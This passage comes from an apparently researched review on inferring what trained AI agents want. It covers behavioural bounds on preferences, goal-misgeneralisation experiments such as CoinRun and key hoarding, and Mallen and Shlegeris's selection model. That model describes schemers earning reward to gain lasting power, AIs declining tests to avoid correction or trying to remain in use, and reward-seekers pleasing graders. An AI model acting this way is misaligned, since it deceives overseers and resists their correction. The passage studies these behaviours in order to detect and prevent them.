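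The formula implies that the old environment must have contained a lot of the new one. Even if treatment 1 always worked at level 1 and treatment 0 never did, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than half of the observed patients were at level 1. In the medical example, treatment 0 works for half of the patients at level 1, so more than two-thirds of the observed patients would have to be at that level.

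### More environments, and vaguer changes

Watching the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds, and Bellot and colleagues prove that it never loosens them. Their result applies when each extra environment fixes some of the variables that the new environment will fix. The observer can take evidence about one treatment from one environment and about the other treatment from another, then keep the tightest bound.

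For example, suppose the new clinic sets every patient's blood pressure and diet, and that among patients who already have that blood pressure and diet, treatment 1 keeps everyone healthy and treatment 0 keeps no one healthy. If 30 per cent of patients in an ordinary clinic match on both, the smallest gap is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Now suppose the AI is also grounded in a clinic that puts everyone on the new diet, where 70 per cent of patients have the right blood pressure. If the treatments work the same way for those patients, the smallest gap there is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the observer can rule out treatment 0 without having seen the AI work in the new clinic.

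So far, the AI has known exactly what the new clinic changes. Bellot and colleagues prove that if it knows only that blood pressure works differently there, the observer cannot rule out any preference gap from −1 to 1, however long the record is. This is because the AI might expect every patient to have the opposite blood pressure from usual, and nobody has seen how any patient fares at the opposite level.

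Partial information about the change restores part of the bound. In one version of the example, the new clinic treats older patients, and the AI knows that 90 per cent of them are at level 1, compared with 40 per cent in its usual clinic. For patients at level 1, the gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then at least −0.55, while the lower bound on the reverse gap is still −1.

Behaviour reveals even less about some motives. By one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the result would have been just as good had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that no record of an AI's behaviour can rule out that it believes its decisions are fair in this sense, or establish that it believes they are even close to fair.

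### If the agent is pursuing a proxy

These results assume the goal is known, but an agent may have learned to pursue a proxy, such as reaching the right end of the corridor instead of the coin. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that maximises its own measure of health. If the observer assumes nothing about how this measure relates to the observed one, both bounds fall to −1, and past behaviour no longer limits what the AI might prefer.

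Suppose instead that the AI's measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient at level 1 is healthy by the observed measure. The smallest gap of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64, and that of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Even with perfect agreement about healthy patients, the smallest gap for treatment 1 would be −0.6, compared with −0.4 when the goal is known, because the AI might also count some ill patients as healthy.

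The bounds allow for every way the two measures could relate in the new clinic, so the observer does not need to know which one holds. But the observer still needs the 90 per cent figure for the old clinic, and may not be able to get it from the AI's behaviour.

### Worst cases and likely cases

The bounds cover every compatible world model, however strange, without assigning probabilities to them, which Bellot and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. A smallest gap of −0.4 therefore does not mean that the AI is likely to prefer treatment 0.

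In the medical example, the observations leave open how patients of types 2, 3 and 5 would fare at level 1 under each treatment. These six unknown outcomes can be filled in 64 ways. Treatment 1 is better in 42 of them, treatment 0 is better in 7, and the two tie in 15. An observer who considered all 64 equally plausible would bet on treatment 1. But if giving treatment 0 in the new clinic would be a disaster, the seven cases where treatment 0 is better are a good reason not to rely on that bet.

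Assumptions about causes can narrow the bounds. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and health, the patients already at level 1 would be a fair sample of how everyone would fare there. Treatment 1 keeps all of them healthy and treatment 0 keeps half, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under the weaker assumption that a third, measured variable accounts for any such hidden connection. But even a true assumption narrows the bounds only if the AI shares it.

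Relaxing the assumptions about the agent widens the bounds again. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's beliefs about its usual clinic differ from the truth by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the estimated bounds fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI reliably prefers an option only when it expects the result to be better by some margin, the observer can't rule anything out unless the smallest gap exceeds that margin. An agent that follows rules, such as never taking a harmful action whatever the expected benefit, may not fit the framework at all.

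### Measuring what the agent believes

An observer who can gradually change the environment can measure the agent's unknown beliefs. Levine describes this method for an agent that chooses between two treatments. The observer varies the conditions and notes when the agent switches treatments.

In the clinic, the observer could tell the AI what share of patients takes the second drug and require it to treat everyone alike. With model A, treatment 1 is better whatever the share. With model B, the advantage of treatment 1 falls steadily from 0.2 when nobody takes the drug to −0.4 when everybody does, so the AI switches to treatment 0 once the share passes one third. The observer can calculate from that switch point and the known advantage of 0.2 that the AI expects an advantage of −0.4 when everybody takes the drug.

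Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalises this method. An observer who knows an agent's goal can recover an approximate causal model from its behaviour, provided the agent knows which intervention is in force and performs nearly as well as possible under a wide range of interventions. This requires watching the agent in many altered environments, which the observer hoped to avoid. If the observer doesn't know the goal, many combinations of goal and world model fit the same behaviour.

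Another approach is to keep the environment fixed and give the agent different tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue any goal from a large set, including goals with many steps. Their method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot pursue together, and its first action indicates which one it is more likely to achieve. Many such choices give an estimate of the probability P that an action leads to a particular state, with an error of at most

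√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest number of steps in a goal and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to a perfect agent. For a perfect agent and a probability of one half, goals of up to 51 steps give an estimate within 0.1. An agent that can pursue only immediate results reveals nothing about these probabilities.

However, this method could not distinguish models A and B in the medical example. It recovers the probabilities of what follows each action in the existing environment, and the two models agree on all of them. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can handle every task in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but may need to know this to adapt when the environment changes.

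The method's guarantee also depends on the agent being competent at a wide range of goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard of success on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, and show that a model reconstructed from behaviour can differ from the real environment on transitions that don't pass. Richens and colleagues had found that imperfect competence can be enough in practice. In a simulated environment with 20 states, their agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a transition that matters.

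Limited perception and randomness also make it harder to infer what an agent knows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the recovery result to agents that choose partly at random, but such agents can do well without learning exactly which strategy is best. If every state looks the same to an agent and its goals concern only what it observes, an observer can learn nothing from its choices about how the environment works.

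An observer can also ask a language model about its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues do not use such answers, because a model's answers about what it would do may differ from what it does. Models also give contradictory answers, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that if a model only produces text, it is unclear which of two conflicting statements should count as its belief.

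*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether beliefs inferred from a model's answers to questions about probabilities can predict decisions left out of the data. Some tests pose the decision in a new way, such as by offering betting odds, or use a subject area that is new to the predictor. Predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. A weak model's stated probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to its choices, even when the observer knows what it has been asked to achieve.

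## What have trained agents done when their environment changed?

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments in which skilled agents turned out to have learned the wrong goal. Before then, people had only argued that this might happen. The paper was an early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralisation.

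### A coin that moved

Koch and colleagues' best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only the coin earned a reward. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it had to learn to run and jump in general rather than memorise a route. They then tested it in new levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles on the way.

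The agent's raw score makes this failure look less complete than it was. In a repeat of the experiment for the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily account for the difference, so its score is weak evidence that it wanted the coin. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

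Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agents earned almost the same reward as before. The agents therefore collected coins only when they happened to run into them.

Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random position in 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of levels, and the agents ran past it less often as that share rose. The reader adamShimi, commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's blog post about the same experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), pointed out that 2 per cent was enough to cut these failures to about a third. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere, so a goal learned from a narrow range of positions carried over to a much wider one.

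### Wrong goal or lost skill?

In the CoinRun tests, Koch and colleagues recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it reached the end without the coin. The two counts can move in opposite directions. As adamShimi noticed, capability failures became more common as more training levels had a randomly placed coin, perhaps because those agents had learned that running right was not enough but were not yet good at anything more complicated.

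For comparison, Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the image that the CoinRun agent saw, and the agent could no longer play properly. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a similar loss of skill in Pong, a table-tennis game. The opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, and their heights have a correlation of 99.6 per cent. Agents that easily beat this opponent could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent from view. Like the CoinRun agent, they had come to depend on something that merely accompanied what mattered, in this case the opponent's paddle. But missing the ball is no sign that a Pong agent wants something other than to win.

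In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues used the distinction to calculate the probability that an agent, rather than a "device", produced a recorded path across a 20-by-20 grid. In their calculation, an agent heads for a particular square and sometimes makes a random move, while a device follows a fixed rule that links whatever is directly in front of it to a move. They calculated how probable the path would be under each explanation, then used Bayes' rule to get the probability that an agent produced it.

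Koch and colleagues tried this on paths they had constructed themselves. The calculation gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that an agent had produced a path to the goal's old location, and the same for a path to the real goal. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route scored about 7 per cent. The calculation can therefore detect competent pursuit of the wrong goal. However, it quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and someone has to decide beforehand which goals are possible and how likely each is.

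### Keys, partners and trees

In another experiment, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in a maze, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys it already held.

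In training, keys were useful only for opening chests, but after the change the agent pursued them even when they no longer helped. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which fits the behaviour about as well. A maze in which new keys kept appearing could distinguish the two, because an agent with the goal adamShimi suggested would never open the chests.

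Shah and colleagues (2022) gave a definition that covers any learning system, not only those trained by reinforcement learning. In the new setting, the system must still be capable of the intended task, fail to do it, and do some other task well. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require the system to still be capable of the intended task. The table applies Shah and colleagues' three conditions to the two experiments above and to three of their own.

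| Case | Intended goal | Goal that fits the new behaviour | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Reach the right end | Running, jumping, avoiding obstacles |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Finding a way through the maze, picking up keys |
| Misleading partner | Visit spheres in the rewarded order | Follow the partner | Crossing the terrain, copying a path |
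| Tree harvesting | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Chopping trees |
| Gopher (language model) | Evaluate an expression with as few questions as possible | Ask at least one question, then evaluate it | Asking for values, arithmetic |

One agent studied by Shah and colleagues moved around a simulated landscape containing coloured spheres. It gained reward for visiting them in the right order and lost reward for mistakes. The order changed from run to run, but in training there was often a partner that knew it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then supplied a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than if it had moved randomly, even though its input included the rewards it was receiving. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck.

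The tree-harvesting agent caused its own distribution shift. It operated on a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees, earned a point for each tree it chopped, and kept learning without resets. New trees appeared more slowly when fewer were left. Under Shah and colleagues' formula, the chance of a new tree at each step was about 29 per cent with nine standing, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none.

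At first the agent chopped so poorly that getting better at it always increased its reward, whichever of the two goals it was learning. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared the grid and received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when at least seven trees were standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

In the online discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one commenter objected that such cases are failures of capability. On this view, the tree agent always wanted the right thing but couldn't foresee that the trees would run out. The objection has some force because the agent did eventually reach the intended behaviour. Its slow recovery doesn't show whether its goal or its foresight was at fault, since an agent on a treeless grid has almost nothing to learn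 from. The partner-following agent is a clearer example of goal misgeneralization because it kept following its partner even as the penalties appeared in its input, though it may never have learned to use them.

Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, shows the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, by first asking for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. Under the looser standard, "ask at least one question" counts as a goal because it predicts Gopher's behaviour better than the intended goal does.

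These examples do not show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to produce it, although they found the partner-following agent by accident. In the online discussion, a member of the team agreed that competent misgeneralisation was not the default for systems of the time, but did not expect this to hold for more general systems.

### Agents with more than one goal

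Some agents' behaviour does not fit any single goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' grids, agents gathered apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. Some agents trained on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer runs, these agents still favoured shields after destroying all the monsters, but they also collected some apples. Their behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and the intended "prefer shields while there are monsters". Training on runs of 100 steps fixed the problem.

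Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that how they chose between goals was often inexplicable. A researcher can tell some agents which goal to pursue by adding a signal to their input. Dorn and colleagues tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment can accidentally act as such signals. Another example may be a maze agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where cheese used to be. A later section examines this agent's network.

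If small features can switch an agent's goal, its average score is a poor guide to what it will do. An agent that gets the coin in 60 per cent of levels might have a weak preference for coins everywhere, or it might always seek the coin against a dark background and never against a light one. In that case, someone who used it only in dark levels would think it had learned the intended goal perfectly.

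### Did the CoinRun agent want to go right?

Moving the coin showed that "get the coin" was the wrong description of the CoinRun agent's goal. "Reach the right end" could also be wrong, because it too is inferred from the agent's behaviour in a limited set of levels.

In another experiment, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line, which seemed to show that they preferred colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. The agents' choices did not show a general preference for colour over shape. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem.

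The agents behaved this way because of how they detect colour. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. An agent that relies on the green grid has trouble detecting a red line, so it heads for the yellow gem even if it has no preference for yellow. Which grid an agent relied on could depend on the random seed, a number that determines its starting weights and training levels.

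Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by comparing each agent's choice between a green and a red line with its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The first choice accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second. This strongly supports the explanation, but there were exceptions, including an agent that preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems. Since agents trained in the same way differed this much, a finding about one agent's preferences may not hold for another.

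Koch and colleagues ran a further test on CoinRun. Their training method produces a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This suggests that the agent's goal was to get to the end wall. The researchers then let the agent pass through that wall. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, whereas an agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back.

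At least three descriptions still fit the agent's behaviour both when the coin was moved and when the wall was permeable. The agent may want to keep moving right, it may want to get past an end wall, or it may want a coin but recognise one only beside an end wall, and run on when it finds none there. An experimenter could distinguish these using short levels with identical, permeable end walls on both sides, a coin beside the left one, and everything in view from the start.

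| What the agent wants | Starts nearer the left wall | Starts nearer the right wall |
|---|---|---|
| To keep moving right | Goes right | Goes right |
| To get past an end wall | Goes left | Goes right |
| A coin beside an end wall | Goes left | Goes left |

An agent that went right both times might just be bad at running left, which it seldom needed to do in training. To check, the experimenter could apply Shah and colleagues' test of capability by measuring how quickly a copy of the agent learns to run left.

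Even a clear result would leave finer distinctions about the agent's goal unresolved. If an agent keeps moving right, only a level with altered controls could show whether its goal is to move right or to press the button that moves it right, as in the two-button example.

### How much variety does training need?

Newer experiments confirm that agents can learn the wrong goal even when some training levels penalise it. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid mazes. In one the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. In the corner and keys mazes, agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the true goal. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that removed most of the goal failures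 in CoinRun would have been too little in the corner and keys mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that train the agent more often on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese falls short whenever the cheese is somewhere unusual, so these methods give it more of those levels. The strongest version calculated the best possible score exactly and worked well even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When the same method estimated the best score from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment, because agents rarely achieved a high score there by chance.

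Another approach is to list the possible goals and ask a person which one is right. The *CoinRun* paper describes a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI that used images from levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about rewards. The method produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the coin, further training produced an agent that got it in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent that pursued both goals equally, with no help from a person, got it in 65.42 per cent. One answer was enough to resolve the ambiguity here only because the intended goal was on the list.

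Larger agents can also be drawn to objects that are no longer useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model that moved through grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached its goal. Without the door, the key was useless but still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. This is milder than hoarding keys at the expense of chests, and the model may have learned the habit in earlier training, since a key in a puzzle usually matters. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses maze agents with one or two successive goals to study how far an agent's training history can predict its behaviour in new settings.

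## Does knowing how an agent was trained settle what it wants?

An observer who cannot work out an agent's goal from its behaviour may still know what developers rewarded during training, in which environments and in what order. That record narrows down the possible goals, but reinforcement learning rewards an agent's behaviour regardless of the goal behind it. In the corridor, a reward for reaching the coin strengthens a tendency to seek the right-hand end just as much as a tendency to seek coins.

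Language models can know about their own training, so a model might also pursue its grader's approval instead of the intended objective. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research points out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that such a model behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

### Motives that get themselves selected

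In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris ask which motives training would strengthen. They call any computation inside an AI that influences its actions a "cognitive pattern". Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. A motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. Like the looser standard for goals, this definition doesn't require the network to contain a part that looks like a motive.

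Their example is an AI learning to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model that judges the work. In simplified form, their causal graph runs:

actions → tests passed and judge's score → reward → influence once the AI is in use → long-term consequences

Reward increases a motive's influence because training strengthens the patterns that favoured rewarded actions. To estimate how strongly training will select a motive, we find the motive's aim on the graph and check whether pursuing that aim would increase the motive's influence.

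Three kinds of motive do as well as possible by this measure. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. Schemers want something further along the graph, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and they earn reward to gain the influence they need to get it. The third kind is a mix of proxies, such as passing the tests and pleasing the judge. Pursuing these together earns the highest reward, even though the AI doesn't care about reward itself.

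If one of the tests expects a wrong answer, all three kinds of AI will give it. An AI that wanted only to write correct code would lose a point, so a flawed reward puts the intended motive at a disadvantage. Training could still produce that motive, because it rarely finds the best possible behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned them more reward.

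The motives would lead to different behaviour later. Developers can reveal the difference with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful.

| What the AI wants | In an honest test | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts, even if developers will then try to remove the tendency | Probably acts as if it might still be in training |
| Influence over its own later behaviour | Declines, to avoid correction | Tries to remain in use |
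| A long-term goal | Probably declines, unless accepting serves the goal better | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A patchwork of proxies | Depends on the proxies | Depends on the proxies, and may resemble training |

The test works only if the AI believes the offer. In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), published by Redwood Research, Mallen warns that developers who train an AI to decline such offers may only teach it to distrust them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a way to change what a model believes without telling it anything during the test. The researchers train two copies of a model on documents that imply the grader has opposite preferences, for example about how to write a loop in a program. They give both copies the same task. The more the copies' behaviour follows the grader's supposed preferences, the more the model is seeking reward.

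Training can also change what an agent believes rather than what it wants. An AI that loses reward for refusing to match a faulty test may come to want to match tests, or it may come to believe that its developers want it to. Convincing it that they don't would change its behaviour only in the second case.

The patchwork of proxies is the hardest candidate to test. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motive is broad enough to cover any behaviour. A reward function can also fit any behaviour if it rewards the agent for its habits. A patchwork therefore yields no predictions until someone lists its proxies.

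### What the selection argument leaves open

All three candidates earn the same reward, so the choice between them depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything apart from selection that makes one motive more likely than another. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a patchwork, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. A patchwork may be faster to run, because a habit tied to a situation needs no reasoning about training. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers. But Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while it serves my long-term goal", which never makes a difference in training. That reasoning might therefore disappear, leaving an AI that simply wants reward.

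Nobody knows how much weight each of these deserves. One reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post objected that counting goals proves nothing without some account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, because there are countless goals of the form "get the coin, except in corridors exactly N cells long", and their number is no reason to expect an agent to have one of them.

The variety of training also affects what an AI comes to want. When an AI faces an unfamiliar task, it has not yet learned a proxy for that task's reward, so training strengthens whichever general motive happens to lead it to the reward. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, the AI may be able to earn them all with a small set of proxies.

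Mallen and Shlegeris also list factors missing from the basic graph. Developers test their models and retrain those that misbehave, which should catch AIs that openly chase reward but may miss a schemer skilled enough to pass. Copies of an AI that share a memory could spread ideas, much as people spread customs. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen regretted not stressing reflection more and said it might be the dominant cause of AI motives. Mallen also expects culture to explain much of what AIs want once they can stay coherent for long enough, as it does for people. If these influences are that strong, even a complete record of training would leave out much of what shapes an AI's motives.

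The order of events in training may matter as well. If an AI is penalised a few times early on for some trick, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris find this kind of dependence on history plausible and say it would make their model much less useful for prediction.

### Agents with known histories

In small agents, at least, researchers can vary the training history and see what changes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in an 8-by-8 maze. An agent earned one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other step. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each of these 12 objects, then gave copies of each agent a second round of training on one of the eight red or black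 objects. Including the 12 originals, this produced 108 agents, each with a different history.

They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. Adding a new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent saw each pair 100 times. Until then, these agents had only seen one object at a time, so their rewards had never depended on how they chose between two.

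Their choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as chess federations do for players, with the difference between two scores determining the odds that an agent chooses one object over the other. If an agent prefers crosses to rings by 3 to 1 and rings to diamonds by 2 to 1, it should prefer crosses to diamonds by 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its preference in an average of 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That average also includes 190 other agents, most of which had trained with a distractor, an object in the maze that gave no reward.

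This is good evidence that choices in some environments can predict choices in others. But the new environments were not very different from the earlier ones, since the agent had already met each object in other pairs.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But crosses were unusually attractive, and an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

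Earlier goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, although the second round of training had rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. For an agent first trained on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened its preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on a red cross from the start. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a bell predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the bell.

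Two agents can therefore have had the same most recent training and still want different things elsewhere.

### Forecasting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young's method, which they call latent policy gradients, replays an agent's training on a tiny stand-in for the agent. The real network has 4.8 million parameters, while the stand-in has ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. A fixed table, called the saliency matrix, converts these ten numbers into a value for each colour and each shape. An object's value, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. In a maze with objects a and b, the stand-in reaches a first with probability

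e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1)

where the 1 represents reaching neither.

The method replays a round of training on a red cross by adjusting the ten numbers in 100 steps, each in the direction that most improves the stand-in's performance. Performance is the probability of reaching the red cross plus a bonus for unpredictability, which keeps that probability below one. The next round starts with the numbers left by the previous one. After the last round, the formula gives a forecast for any pair of objects.

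The saliency matrix determines how fast the stand-in learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. Brown and Young fitted the matrix, the size of the bonus and the starting value of the ten numbers to the choices of real agents. These make up 57 parameters, which are the same for every agent.

Their published figures show how much history can matter. Suppose that two agents finish by training on a red cross until they stop improving, but one of them trained on a red diamond first. Working through the method for a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond gives these forecasts:

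| Training history | Reaches blue cross | Reaches red diamond | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 6% | 82% | 13% |

Both stand-ins value the red cross itself equally, so a test with only a red cross could not distinguish them.

Brown and Young also tested the method on kinds of training not used to fit it. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the forecast probabilities equal the observed frequencies.

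| Histories used for fitting | Histories forecast | Error of the method | Error of giving every outcome equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of all histories | The remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| One round of training | Two rounds | 0.185 | 0.378 |
| No distractor | With a distractor | 0.154 | 0.366 |

The method roughly halves the error even for agents with two-round histories, although it was fitted only to agents with one round. Observing the agent itself is still more accurate, since scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices have an error of 0.092. On the data used to fit it, the method picked the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases, or 79.0 per cent when the calculation ignored the chance of reaching neither object.

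A version that used only the last round of training did much worse on two-round histories, with an error of 0.264. A version given both goals but not their order had an error of 0.202. So the goal the agent learned earlier matters a lot, and the order in which it learned the two goals matters less.

These forecasts use more than the training history. The 57 figures came from watching similar agents choose between objects in the same kinds of maze that the forecasts covered. Someone who had only the reward function and the training mazes could not have known that crosses would matter so much more than diamonds. The observer still needs to see behaviour in varied environments, but some of that behaviour can come from similar agents.

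Predicting what an agent wants from agents trained in similar ways can also mislead. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so their data don't show how much two agents with the same history would differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Just one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so a forecast based on the other 511 would have been wrong about it.

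### Do agents learn the simplest goal?

If networks reliably favoured some kinds of goal, an observer could use that bias to choose between goals that fit the training equally well. For example, if nine in ten networks trained in the original corridor sought the right end, the observer should start from odds of 9 to 1 in favour of that goal. An observer who always chose that goal would be wrong about one agent in ten.

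*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a blog post, conjectures that agents learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. It argues that a simpler goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters and leaves more free to vary, so training should be more likely to find it. In a network with three parameters, for example, a goal that fixes one parameter has a plane of solutions, while a goal that fixes two has only a line.

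The conjecture fits the CoinRun agent, for which "go to the end of the level" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". It also fits the tree-chopping agent, which chopped indiscriminately before it learned restraint. But the post reports no experiments, and it is easy to call a goal simpler after seeing that the agent learned it. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how many solutions there are.

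Brown and Young's results are also evidence against judging a goal's simplicity by its description in English. "Go to crosses" and "go to diamonds" are equally simple to say, yet in their fitted model the cross has about two and a half times the diamond's effective learning rate. The relevant measure is how easily a particular network picks up a feature in a particular kind of image. They attribute the general advantage of shape over colour to the type of network they used, which earlier research had found to favour shape when classifying images.

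Even that preference depends on details such as how the image is shrunk for the network. In the earlier maze experiment, agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, so they seemed to follow colour rather than shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the image had made lines invisible about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. Someone who knew the network's bias but not how the image was processed could easily have predicted the wrong choice.

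Developers can also try to reduce the influence of bias on what an agent learns to pursue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can come close to the highest average reward while pursuing a proxy, because levels where the proxy fails may be too rare to affect the average much. This cannot happen if training comes close to minimising the agent's worst expected shortfall from the best possible score, because failing badly on even one rare kind of level would make that shortfall large. The guarantee covers only agents that reach this standard, and existing training methods don't always produce them.

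### From mazes to language models

Brown and Young hope to forecast the motives of language models in the same way. Their research agenda, *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026), rests on four assumptions: that behaviour in new situations has some structure, that a few interpretable quantities can capture it, that training information alone can predict those quantities, and that what researchers learn from some models will carry over to other kinds of training and use. They see direct evidence for the first two in language models, though they note that these models' behaviour can also depend heavily on context. They have only indirect evidence for the other two, such as how regularly a model's skill at predicting text improves with the scale of training. They are most uncertain about whether the approach will scale to language models.

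One obstacle is that nobody has a list of the relevant features for a language model. The maze experimenters had one because they built every object from a colour and a shape. A model rewarded for a polite and accurate answer might come to value politeness, accuracy, agreement with the user or something that has no name. Brown and Young's method also adds up the values of separate features, so it would fail for an AI that valued honesty with its users but not with their competitors.

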